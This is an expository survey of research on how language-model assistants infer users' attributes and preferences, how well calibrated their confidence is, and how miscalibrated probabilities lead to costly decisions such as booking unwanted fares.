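An assistant usually has to infer facts about its users from what they have written. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. They scored the models' guesses against labels assigned by human readers. The best model's first guess matched the label in 85% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95%.

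These figures measure accuracy, not calibration. They imply that the second or third guess was right in another 10% of cases, which gives an average probability for each rank. But an assistant that gave every first guess 85% would treat an obvious case (a user who mentions her husband and her pregnancy) the same as a vague one. Staab and colleagues' headline results don't show whether the models could distinguish these cases.

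AutoProfiler, the system Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used GPT-4 to infer Reddit users' attributes from their posts and rated its confidence in each inference from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers independently checked 1,000 inferences and counted an inference as correct only if both agreed it was.

| Confidence score | Share of inferences | Judged correct | 95% interval |
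|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 85% | 15.0–99.5% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 88% | 26.7–99.3% |
| 3 | 1.53% | 93% | 70.7–98.7% |
| 4 | 15.43% | 100% | 97.6–100% |
| 5 | 82.85% | 100% | 99.5–100% |

Accuracy seems to rise with confidence, but the table has too little data at low scores to show whether the scores separate right inferences from wrong ones. More than 98% of the inferences had a score of 4 or 5, and the checkers found no errors among them. A score of 1 was so rare that a sample of 1,000 inferences would be expected to contain less than one, and the interval for accuracy at that score is very wide. Du and colleagues also did not define a score of 3 or 4 as a particular probability, so the frequency of correct inferences cannot be compared with a stated probability.

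The checkers also had no independent record of the Reddit users' lives, so they could judge whether an inference followed from the posts but not whether it was true. In a second test, on Twitter posts with names and places masked, they could compare inferences about researchers and doctoral students with those people's own web pages and professional profiles. GPT-4's inferences were right in 88% and 90% of cases, and GPT-5's in 90% and 91%. The two tests used different people and texts, so the drop from 100% may have several causes, but it fits the suspicion that checking inferences against the text they came from makes them look more accurate than they are.

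Du and colleagues also repeated Staab and colleagues' method with newer models on invented people whose attributes were known. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4, at 72% against 69% for age, 68% against 67% for income and 85% against 80% for location. AutoProfiler with GPT-5 reached 85% for age and 79% for income, so the text contained more information than the simpler method had found. These results again cover only accuracy. If a model's guess about income is wrong in a third or even a fifth of cases, an assistant needs an estimate of how likely the guess is to be wrong for a particular user.

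### Stated confidence in 2026 models

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared newer models' confidence with a recorded fact. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers by hand to the question of what happiness is. Six models matched each answer to one of the three writers and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

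| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose average confidence nearly equalled its accuracy. But GPT-5.6 Sol was still not calibrated, because it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more confident when wrong. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, which is less common than overconfidence. When Lee asked it to divide 100% among the three writers, its first choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the true writer only 59% on average.

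Lee's more than 1,000 sessions all concern the same three people, so they don't measure how well calibrated the models are across users. The example is also deliberately unusual, since the youngest writer gave the most formal answer. If adults write 80% of such answers, a calibrated model should assign an 80% probability that the writer is an adult, and it will be wrong about this student. A model that looks overconfident here might be better calibrated on typical writers.

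The effects of changing the prompt are more informative, because the people stay the same. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. When the models had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without a list of options, Claude Fable 5 gave an acceptable estimate (a range that included 17, or a single age within three years of it) in only 26% of cases. GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 never did. The list of three ages had provided much of the evidence. A developer who tests a model by giving it three possible user types may similarly overestimate its accuracy if the model won't have such a list for real users.

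### When other people judge the inferences

Many tests of personalised assistants use invented users, whose attributes can be easier to infer than those of real people. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a study by Chen and colleagues, in which a classifier predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from the internal activations of a Llama 2 model. The classifier was right in 94% to 98% of role-played conversations. But a simple classifier given only the words and letter sequences in the conversations did about as well, at 92% to 98%. The role-played users' wording made their attributes so obvious that the high accuracy was weak evidence about the language model.

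*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared real and synthetic conversations. Llama 3.3 70B extracted lasting attributes, such as "user is a Java developer", from the histories of 47 real chatbot users and 30 synthetic ones. Three paid annotators then marked each of 1,983 attributes as plausible, uncertain or unsupported. The share marked uncertain or unsupported was 22 percentage points higher for the real users.

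The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the doubtful attributes by what was wrong with them. In 54% of cases, the extraction model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In 20%, the evidence was missing. In another 16%, the model had confused the content of a task with the user's life, for example by crediting the user with five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. In all three kinds of error, the model was overconfident, treating weak evidence as strong.

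Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration. The extraction model gave each attribute a confidence score, but they used it only to discard attributes below 0.4. They could have compared the remaining scores with the annotators' verdicts, but the result would have been hard to interpret, because the annotators were not the users and judged whether the conversation supported an attribute. The user who asked for one translation may be learning French even if the conversation doesn't show it. If annotators accepted 70% of the attributes to which a model gave 70% confidence, the model would be calibrated to what strangers find plausible, which can differ from what is true.

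The annotators also often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Part of any measured calibration error would therefore come from noise in their labels.

Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.4 caught only 48% of the attributes the annotators had found problematic. With a prompt that described the typical errors, it caught 97%, but the annotators had accepted more than half of the attributes it flagged. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, caught 93% after training on the annotators' verdicts, and about 59% of its flags were correct.

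In a further test, three annotators and five language models decided which of a user's attributes should influence the answer to a new request. The models agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.60) more than the people did (0.43), but models and people agreed less (0.30). People considered about 20% of the attributes relevant, while the models considered 40% to 60% relevant. Several models can therefore share a wrong view of a user, and an assistant that treats their agreement as confirmation will be overconfident.

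Users can judge whether an inference about their age or income is true, but they are much worse at predicting which inferences a model will make. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States what a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants' answers were only slightly better than chance. A user may therefore not think to correct an assistant's wrong inference about her income unless the assistant tells her about it.

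## Inferring preferences from a user's choices over several rounds

An assistant that has booked flights for a user has seen which ones she chose and which she turned down. Each choice is evidence about what she values, so the assistant's probabilities should become more definite as choices accumulate. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used the flight task described earlier, in which a user has a weight for each of four features, because a short program can calculate the correct probabilities exactly.

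### How an ideal assistant learns from choices

The program, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, first gives every possible set of weights the same probability. After each choice, it discards the sets that would have led the user to pick a different flight, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for weights that fit the choice and 0 for weights that do not.

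A smaller version shows the steps with two features, price and duration, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a user's weight for each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the two weights are not both zero. That makes 24 possible users.

1. The user picks a flight that is 0.3 cheaper and 0.2 longer than the alternative. Her weights must then satisfy −0.3 θ(price) + 0.2 θ(duration) > 0, which is true of 12 of the 24 sets. The probability that she prefers low fares rises from 10/24, or 42%, to 9/12, or 75%.
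2. Next she picks a flight that is 0.1 more expensive and 0.4 shorter. Only three sets of weights fit both choices: (−1, −1), (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Each now has a probability of one third, and under all three she likes flights to be cheap and short.

To recommend a flight, the ideal assistant averages the weights, here −0.83 for price and −0.67 for duration, and picks the flight with the highest utility under those averages. Because utility is a weighted sum, this flight also has the highest expected utility. It is usually, but not always, the flight that the user is most likely to choose. If one flight has slightly higher utility under two of the three remaining sets of weights, and another has much higher utility under the third, the second flight can have the higher expected utility.

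Observing more choices would never distinguish a user with weights (−1, −1) from one with weights (−0.5, −0.5), because both always pick the same flight. An assistant can therefore be certain which flight a user will choose and still be uncertain how strongly she prefers it.

### Language models on the same task

Four features give 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, and Qiu and colleagues simulated all of them. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers also tested it on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

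| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

The ideal assistant reaches only 81% because five choices are usually consistent with several sets of weights, which imply different choices among new flights. Most of the language models improved little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B was still at 37% after 30 rounds, and asking it to reason step by step raised this only to 39%. The human results in the table come from 720 participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved more than most of the models but also fell far short of the ideal.

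A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from a failure to use a correct one. To distinguish the two, Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5. For price, 1 meant a strong preference for cheap flights and 5 meant a strong preference for expensive ones. For the open models, they used the token probabilities of the five digits. They asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a probability for each rating. A program then used the ideal assistant's method to turn these probabilities into recommendations.

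The program's recommendations were usually better than the models' own. After five rounds, they raised accuracy from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it slightly for the small Qwen model. So most of these models had some information about the user that they did not use. In another test, the researchers described the ideal assistant's posterior to Gemma in words. Gemma's own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, while those the program derived from Gemma's ratings were right 62% of the time.

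These percentages do not show whether the probabilities were calibrated, because the program uses only the average weight for each feature. A model that puts all its probability on a rating of 2 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 3 both give an average weight of −0.5, and so the same recommendation. Only the first would be badly wrong if the true rating were 1. Qiu and colleagues plot one example in which Gemma kept giving high probability to weights that the user's choices had ruled out.

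### Training on guesses and on true answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the small models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended the ideal assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

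| Model | Before training | Trained on true answers | Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the ideal assistant's guesses works better than training on correct answers because the guesses always follow from the choices so far, whereas the correct answer in the first round depends on weights the model cannot know. The errors in the guesses are not what helps, since Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones. The method also does not require the right prior. Gemma still reached 66% when the ideal assistant that taught it had started from a prior opposed to Gemma's own.

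The training also helped on other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending real products from a shopping site rose from 54% to 73% after Bayesian teaching on flights, compared with 84% after training on shopping itself.

Training does not always transfer to new kinds of task. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses its own questions. Before recommending a film, the model writes down its estimate of the user's weights on eight attributes. With training, the recommended film's average rank improved from 0.50 to 0.10, where 0 is the user's favourite and 1 is their least favourite. But training on two kinds of task, such as finding a user's taste in films and guessing a secret word, hardly helped with a third kind. Flights and shopping both involve picking the best of a few options after seeing earlier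 picks, which may be why the skill carried over between them.

Bayesian teaching, which trains a model on the ideal assistant's guesses, could in theory harm calibration. A model trained on the true answers minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving each flight the probability that the user will choose it, given the evidence. A model trained on the guesses minimises its loss by giving the guessed flight a probability of 100%, even after one round, when the guess is right only 58% of the time.

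### Beliefs decoded from inside the network

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the ideal assistant's probabilities in the internal activations of the models Qiu and colleagues had trained, concentrating on Gemma. In the fifth round, the version of Gemma trained on guesses recommended the same flight as the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, and the version trained on true answers did so in 69%. When the version trained on guesses disagreed with the ideal assistant, it tended to recommend that assistant's second choice.

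To read a belief from the activations, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple function that predicts the ideal assistant's distribution over the five possible values of each weight. They measured error as the divergence between the predicted distribution and the ideal assistant's, which is zero when the two are identical. In the middle layers, the error fell to 0.25 for the version trained on guesses and 0.40 for the version trained on true answers. Giving all five values equal probability would produce an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the untrained model did little better.

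A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, the researchers replaced part of the activations with a pattern typical of some other preference, such as a liking for expensive flights. They then compared the new recommendation with what the ideal assistant would recommend under the changed belief, giving equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The version trained on guesses responded correctly in 77% of cases, compared with 52% for the version trained on true answers.

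They also gave the decoded beliefs to a program that calculates expected utility. For the version trained on guesses, agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs rather than how it used them. For the version trained on true answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which means it had encoded more about the user than its recommendations reflected.

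### Accuracy, agreement with Bayes and calibration

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that both trained versions were more decisive than the ideal assistant. The flight they recommended had an average token probability of 74% (trained on guesses) or 72% (trained on true answers), compared with 46% for the ideal assistant. This looks like overconfidence, but the 46% is not a forecast of what the user will choose. The researchers obtained it by converting expected utilities into probabilities with the softmax formula:

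P(flight j) = exp(β × EUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β × EUₖ)

This comparison uses β = 1, and a higher β gives the best flight a higher probability. The ideal assistant's recommendations were right 81% of the time, so a forecast of 46% would be far too low.

The fairer test of overconfidence is to compare each model's average probability with its accuracy.

| Gemma 2 9B trained on | Agrees with the ideal assistant | Matches the user's choice | Average probability of the recommended flight |
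|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 69% | 61% | 72% |
| The ideal assistant's guesses | 84% | 76% | 74% |

The accuracy figures come from Qiu and colleagues and the other figures from Tsvilodub and colleagues. Their tests differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the version trained on true answers was overconfident by about 11 points and the version trained on guesses had almost no bias on average. The averages therefore don't show the harm that Bayesian teaching could do in theory. A reliability diagram still might, since probabilities that are too high in early rounds and too low in later ones can cancel out in an average.

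Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, show why a model needs more than calibration when evidence arrives in stages. The ideal assistant is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. If it gave every recommendation a confidence of 69.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated over an equal number of recommendations from each of those rounds, but its confidence would not reflect what it had learned in between. Li and colleagues therefore also require that, when new evidence changes the chance of being right, the confidence change by the same amount. In the flight task, this means checking calibration separately after each round.

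Published calibration tests for latent preferences seem to be very rare, and there may be none in which a language model states the probabilities. When Puech and colleagues checked simulated students' choices, two researchers agreed with 85% of the choices that had an estimate of 0.9, which gives only one point on a reliability diagram. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) comes closer, but it tests a statistical model that predicts which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. The researchers sorted the predictions into ten groups and found that the observed choices tracked the predicted probabilities, though the model was somewhat overconfident in the most one-sided comparisons. The same check would work for a language model's probabilities, because it needs only a record of what each user chose.

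### When the users are real people

Simulated users always choose according to their preference weights, and unusual tastes are as common among them as typical ones. So Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who rated their preferences and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three.

The untrained models still did not improve over the rounds, but they did well with these people from the start, probably because real travellers are fairly predictable and most want cheap flights. When the researchers limited the simulated users to weights that participants had reported, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%. The models' priors explain this only in part. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted that users would prefer cheaper, shorter and earlier flights, as most travellers plausibly do, but Gemma gave most of the probability to "no preference" for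 every feature except the number of stops.

A prior that suits most travellers can make an assistant appear to have learned about a user when it has not. In another test on new flights, where each participant's stated preferences determined the right answer, untrained Gemma was the most accurate before the first round, then got worse as it saw more choices. The version trained on guesses improved and ended up more accurate.

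The trained models and the ideal assistant were less accurate with people than with simulated users. Only 60% of participants' choices matched the flight that their own ratings implied. Some mismatches may be careless choices, and others may arise because five ratings describe a person's preferences only crudely. Either kind is a serious problem for an assistant that assigns zero likelihood to any weights that don't fit a choice, because a single inconsistent choice permanently eliminates the user's true weights. The models trained on the ideal assistant's guesses did better with people than the ideal assistant did. The trained Gemma model also outperformed it in simulations where 10% to 60% of the choices were wrong.

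When people's words and choices conflict, an assistant must decide how much weight to give each. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares predictions based on what people said they wanted with predictions based on what they had chosen. When the two predictions differed, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely to follow the stated preference than one built on GPT-5.4. Two assistants can therefore reach different conclusions about the same user from the same evidence, and the only way to tell which one weighs her words correctly is to check their predictions against her later choices.

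### Assuming that people choose too rationally

The usual way to account for slips is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* describes this with the softmax formula above, using the user's own utilities in place of expected ones. The parameter β measures how rational she is. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. An assistant that sets β too high will be too confident in what it infers about her preferences from each choice.

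Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer refundable or non-refundable fares, and the kind she prefers is worth one unit more to her. If β is 1.1, she picks that kind 75% of the time. An assistant that assumes β is 2.9 expects her to pick it 95% of the time. Each non-refundable booking should multiply the odds that she prefers non-refundable fares by 3, but the assistant multiplies them by 19. Each refundable booking should divide those odds by 3, but the assistant divides them by 19.

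| Past bookings | Correct probability that she prefers non-refundable fares | Assistant's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 non-refundable | 75% | 95% |
| 2 non-refundable | 90% | 99.7% |
| 2 non-refundable, 1 refundable | 75% | 95% |
| 3 non-refundable | 96% | 99.99% |

The assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly but is still overconfident in every row. After three matching bookings, the error is only about four points, but the assistant puts its chance of being wrong at about 1 in 7,000 when it is 1 in 28. The mixed record in the third row is also evidence about β. Three bookings would include at least one of each kind 56% of the time if β were 1.1, but only 14% of the time if it were 2.9. An assistant that treated β as unknown would therefore become less confident that β is 2.9 after such a record.

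Language models seem to overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had five models predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, on 9,831 problems that had each been answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed the rule less closely than people did, and GPT-4 Turbo's predictions sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

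In a second experiment, the models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and at 0.97 with the ranking people gave in an earlier study. People also overestimate how rational others are, so a human reviewer might find a model's overconfident inference reasonable.

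Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and measured predictions and rankings without asking for posteriors, so their results imply overconfidence about preferences but don't measure it. The direction of the error could differ in the flight task, where the untrained models mostly failed to learn from choices. Overconfidence of the kind in the table is more likely in a model that does update on each choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a sign of it in their trained models, whose decoded beliefs were much more concentrated than the ideal assistant's when some of the user's choices were random. To match the ideal assistant's beliefs, the researchers had to raise each decoded probability to a power of about 0.2 and rescale, which turns a split of 90% to 10% into 61% to 39%. They suspect that the probes caused part of the gap, because they had fitted them only on users who never made mistakes.

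### Preferences that emerge in conversation

A user's answers to questions can reveal preferences too. In the benchmark that included the Mumbai restaurant example, Tsaknakis and colleagues gave each simulated user one to three hidden preferences for question answering and three for text summaries. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. After each reply it produced a full answer, and GPT-4o judged whether that answer satisfied all the preferences. Across these tasks and a game of 20 Questions, success ranged from 32% to 98% and generally fell as the number of preferences rose.

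Some of that fall is arithmetic. An assistant that satisfies each preference 80% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy three at once only 51% of the time. The scores are also inflated in one respect, because a conversation ended in success as soon as any answer passed. In ordinary use there is no judge, so the assistant would have to estimate the probability that it had learned enough to stop asking, which the benchmark does not require it to report.

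### Results on newer models

The models in the flight experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters against exact Bayesian updating over several turns of conversation. In one task, the model also had to infer what kind of person was describing the evidence. Larger models accumulated evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the correct posterior.

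Reasoning models from 2026 can calculate a posterior very well when the evidence is simple. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With at most one yes-or-no feature per case, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that affected a decision when they reasoned first. With three or five features, errors in the probabilities made some decisions worse. This was partly because the correct answer depended only on how many features were present, which the models had to infer from the data. When the researchers scored the same replies against frequencies for specific combinations of features, the errors shrank. An assistant faces a similar difficulty with a user's flight bookings, since nobody tells it whether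 she weighs price and stops separately or avoids any flight with two stops.

Real users' records are much harder to interpret than a table. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 to 44 days of daily logs from 42 people, covering meals, work, shopping and other activities, and added synthetic events to fill the gaps. Each participant also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers asked 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict those answers. With the full log, the best model predicted 55.0% of them correctly. The best score was 73.2% when the models also received each person's profile and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers.

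Given only the log, even the best model got about 45% of the answers wrong, so an assistant would need a way to identify which of its predictions to trust. The benchmark does not test this ability. Each model had to pick a single answer, and declining to answer scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so identifying its weak guesses could not have raised a model's score.

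## How a wrong probability becomes a wrong decision

A wrong probability costs the user something only if it leads the assistant to a different action, and that depends on the payoffs. Suppose that booking the non-refundable fare gains 10 units of utility if the user wants it. If she does not, booking loses 30, because she then holds a ticket she cannot cancel. Doing nothing gives 0. (These figures are invented too.)

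### The decision threshold

If p is the probability that the user wants the fare, the expected utility of booking it is

EU(book) = 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is positive when p is above 0.75, so an assistant that maximises expected utility books above that probability and does nothing below it. For a gain of G and a loss of L, the decision threshold is

t = L / (G + L)

The threshold for booking depends only on the ratio of L, the loss from an unwanted ticket, to G, the gain from a wanted one. With a gain of 10, the threshold would be 50% if the loss were 10, and 90% if it were 90. One third of users with a tentative meeting want the fare, so with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, booking for them would lose 16.7 on average.

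Doing nothing can also leave a user worse off, for example when she misses a fare she wanted. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers this. G becomes how much better booking is than doing nothing for a user who wants the fare, and L becomes how much worse it is for a user who doesn't.

### Three wrong probabilities

In the table, the true probability is the share of users with that stated probability who want the fare.

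| Stated | True | Assistant's action | Utility it expects | Utility it gets | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | books | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 97% | 80% | books | 8.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest error is the only one that leads to a worse decision. An assistant that states 85% when the truth is 70% books a ticket it should not have booked, and loses 2 per user on average. When it states 97% and the truth is 80%, the error is slightly larger, but booking is still right. Although one in five of these users loses 30, no other action would have done better on average with the same information.

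The 30-point gap in the last row doesn't change the decision, because both numbers are below the 75% threshold. But if the airline allowed cancellation for a small fee, so that an unwanted booking lost only 10, the threshold would be 50% and the assistant would forgo a gain of 4 per user by not booking. It might also never discover its error, because it would get no feedback on tickets it didn't book.

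### The most that an error can cost

Let p be the stated probability and q the true one. If both are on the same side of the threshold t, the assistant takes the best action and its regret is zero. If they are on opposite sides, it takes the wrong action and loses the difference in expected utility between the two:

regret = (G + L) × |q − t|

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this formula for any choice between two actions with a yes-or-no outcome. Because t lies between p and q in the costly case, the distance from q to t cannot exceed the distance from q to p. Therefore

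regret ≤ (G + L) × |p − q|

For the user with a stated probability of 85% and a true probability of 70%, the limit on regret is 40 × 0.15 = 6, and the actual regret is 2. Regret is close to the limit when the stated probability is just past the threshold. For example, a stated 76% and a true 61% are also 15 points apart, but the regret is 5.6.

Once the stated probability is over the threshold, how far over doesn't matter. If the true probability is 70%, stating 76% and stating 99% both lead to a loss of 2. Extreme overconfidence is dangerous because it crosses more of the thresholds an assistant might face. An assistant that also considers a refundable fare or a later flight has several thresholds, so the same error is more likely to cross one of them.

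Averaged over users, the regret from miscalibration is at most (G + L) times the ECE, if the ECE treats each stated value separately. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this into a general measure, the calibration decision loss. It is the largest average loss that miscalibration causes in any decision task whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They show that

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

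With two actions, the factor of 2 arises because G and L can each be as large as 1. The worst-case loss for an ECE of 0.10 can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 20% of the range of payoffs.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no decision maker who trusts the forecasts could gain by responding to them differently. Any miscalibrated forecaster therefore causes losses under some payoffs, though perhaps not under any that an assistant will encounter. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) proposes choosing a decision threshold that keeps the worst-case regret small when developers know only an upper limit on the miscalibration.

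### The same ECE under different payoffs

Hu and Wu use the example of a weather forecaster to show that a nonzero ECE does not always lead to worse decisions. On half of the days, the forecaster states a 40% chance of rain, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecaster states 60%, and it rains on 80%. Both forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.20. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the stated chance is at least 50% loses nothing from these errors, because correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would not change any of their decisions.

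With the same numbers, the flight assistant would never book, because 60% is below its threshold of 75%. But 80% of the users in the upper half want the fare, so booking for everyone in that half would gain an average of 2 per user there, or 1 per user overall.

The three forecasters from the calendar example (60% for everyone, a correct 33% or 75%, and an exaggerated 5% or 95%) show how much their ranking can depend on the payoffs. The table gives the average utility per user for each forecaster when a ticket the user wants gains 10.

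| Loss from an unwanted ticket | Threshold | Base rate (ECE 0) | Calendar (ECE 0) | Exaggerated (ECE 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 80% | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

When an unwanted ticket loses 20, the exaggerated forecaster does as well as the best available one. It also does better than the base-rate forecaster, which is perfectly calibrated but never leads to a booking. A developer who chose between the exaggerated and base-rate forecasters by ECE would pick the base-rate one, which is worse here. When the loss is 40, the exaggerated forecaster leads to bookings for 64 users in 100 who should have had none, and the base-rate forecaster is the safer choice. At a loss of 30, those 64 users are exactly at the threshold, so booking for them breaks even on average.

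Current models' overconfidence does more harm when the stakes are high. When GPT-5.2 gave its own answers a 95% probability of being right, 85% of them were, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its answers 100%, 79% were. If the models were equally overconfident about users' wishes, an assistant with a booking threshold of 75% would lose nothing by trusting these probabilities, because both 85% and 79% are above the threshold. If an unwanted ticket lost 90, the threshold would be 90%, and each of those bookings would lose 5 on average with GPT-5.2 and 11 with Gemini.

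### Calibrated probabilities that still lose utility

An assistant can also lose utility when its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of grouping loss, a model gave a probability of 80% for every user in two equally large groups, although 99% of users in one group and 61% in the other wanted the fare. With the original payoffs, the assistant books for everyone and gains 40 × 0.80 − 30 = 2 per user.

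An assistant that could tell the groups apart would book for one, gaining 9.6 per user, and do nothing for the other, where booking would lose 5.6 per user. It would average 4.8 per user, 2.8 more than the calibrated assistant that uses the 80%. The calibrated assistant has a perfect reliability diagram, but it loses more per user than the one that stated 85% when the truth was 70%.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the total regret into two parts. Calibration regret is what an assistant would gain by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of the event at that probability. Grouping regret is the additional gain from knowing the best possible forecast for each user. The researchers also prove that no decision rule based only on the stated probability can beat recalibrating it and then applying the threshold.

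Developers can estimate the variance of the true probabilities behind a stated number, but the variance alone does not determine the regret. For a recalibrated probability c at or above the threshold, Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a lower limit:

grouping regret ≥ (G + L) × [variance − (1 − c)(c − t)]

or zero if the bracket is negative. Here the variance is 0.19² = 0.0361, and the limit is 40 × (0.0361 − 0.2 × 0.05) = 1.04. A developer who knew only the variance could therefore be sure of losing at least 1.04 per user, against a true figure of 2.8. If an unwanted ticket lost only 10, the threshold would be 50%, booking for both groups would be right, and the distinction between them would be worth nothing.

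### Calibration for a chosen set of decisions

If the payoffs determine which errors matter, a model may need to be calibrated only for the decisions it will serve. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls this decision calibration. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of possible payoffs if the average loss calculated from its forecasts equals the average loss that actually occurs, for every combination of those payoffs and the decision rules that are optimal for them.

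This guarantees two things to a decision maker whose payoffs are in the set. She cannot do better by using a rule suited to someone else's payoffs, and she knows in advance how much she will lose on average. The assistant that stated 97% when the truth was 80% took the right action but lacked the second guarantee, since it expected an average of 8.8 per user and got 2. Such an error matters when the assistant compares booking with an alternative such as asking the user.

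To check the probabilities behind one decision, developers can group users by whether the assistant would book the fare or do nothing, then compare each group's average stated probability with the share who wanted the fare. This is much easier than checking every stated number, but weaker. Suppose the assistant states 80% for some users, of whom 70% want the fare, and 90% for equally many others, all of whom want it. Both averages are 85%, so the group passes the check, yet the assistant loses 2 per user on those to whom it gave 80%.

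Requiring the same agreement at every possible threshold would expose this error, and for a yes-or-no attribute it amounts to ordinary calibration. For an attribute with many values, the data needed to check joint calibration can grow exponentially with the number of values. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed to check decision calibration, which covers all decisions with a limited number of actions, grow only polynomially. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, and Zhao and colleagues used an approximation in their own experiments.

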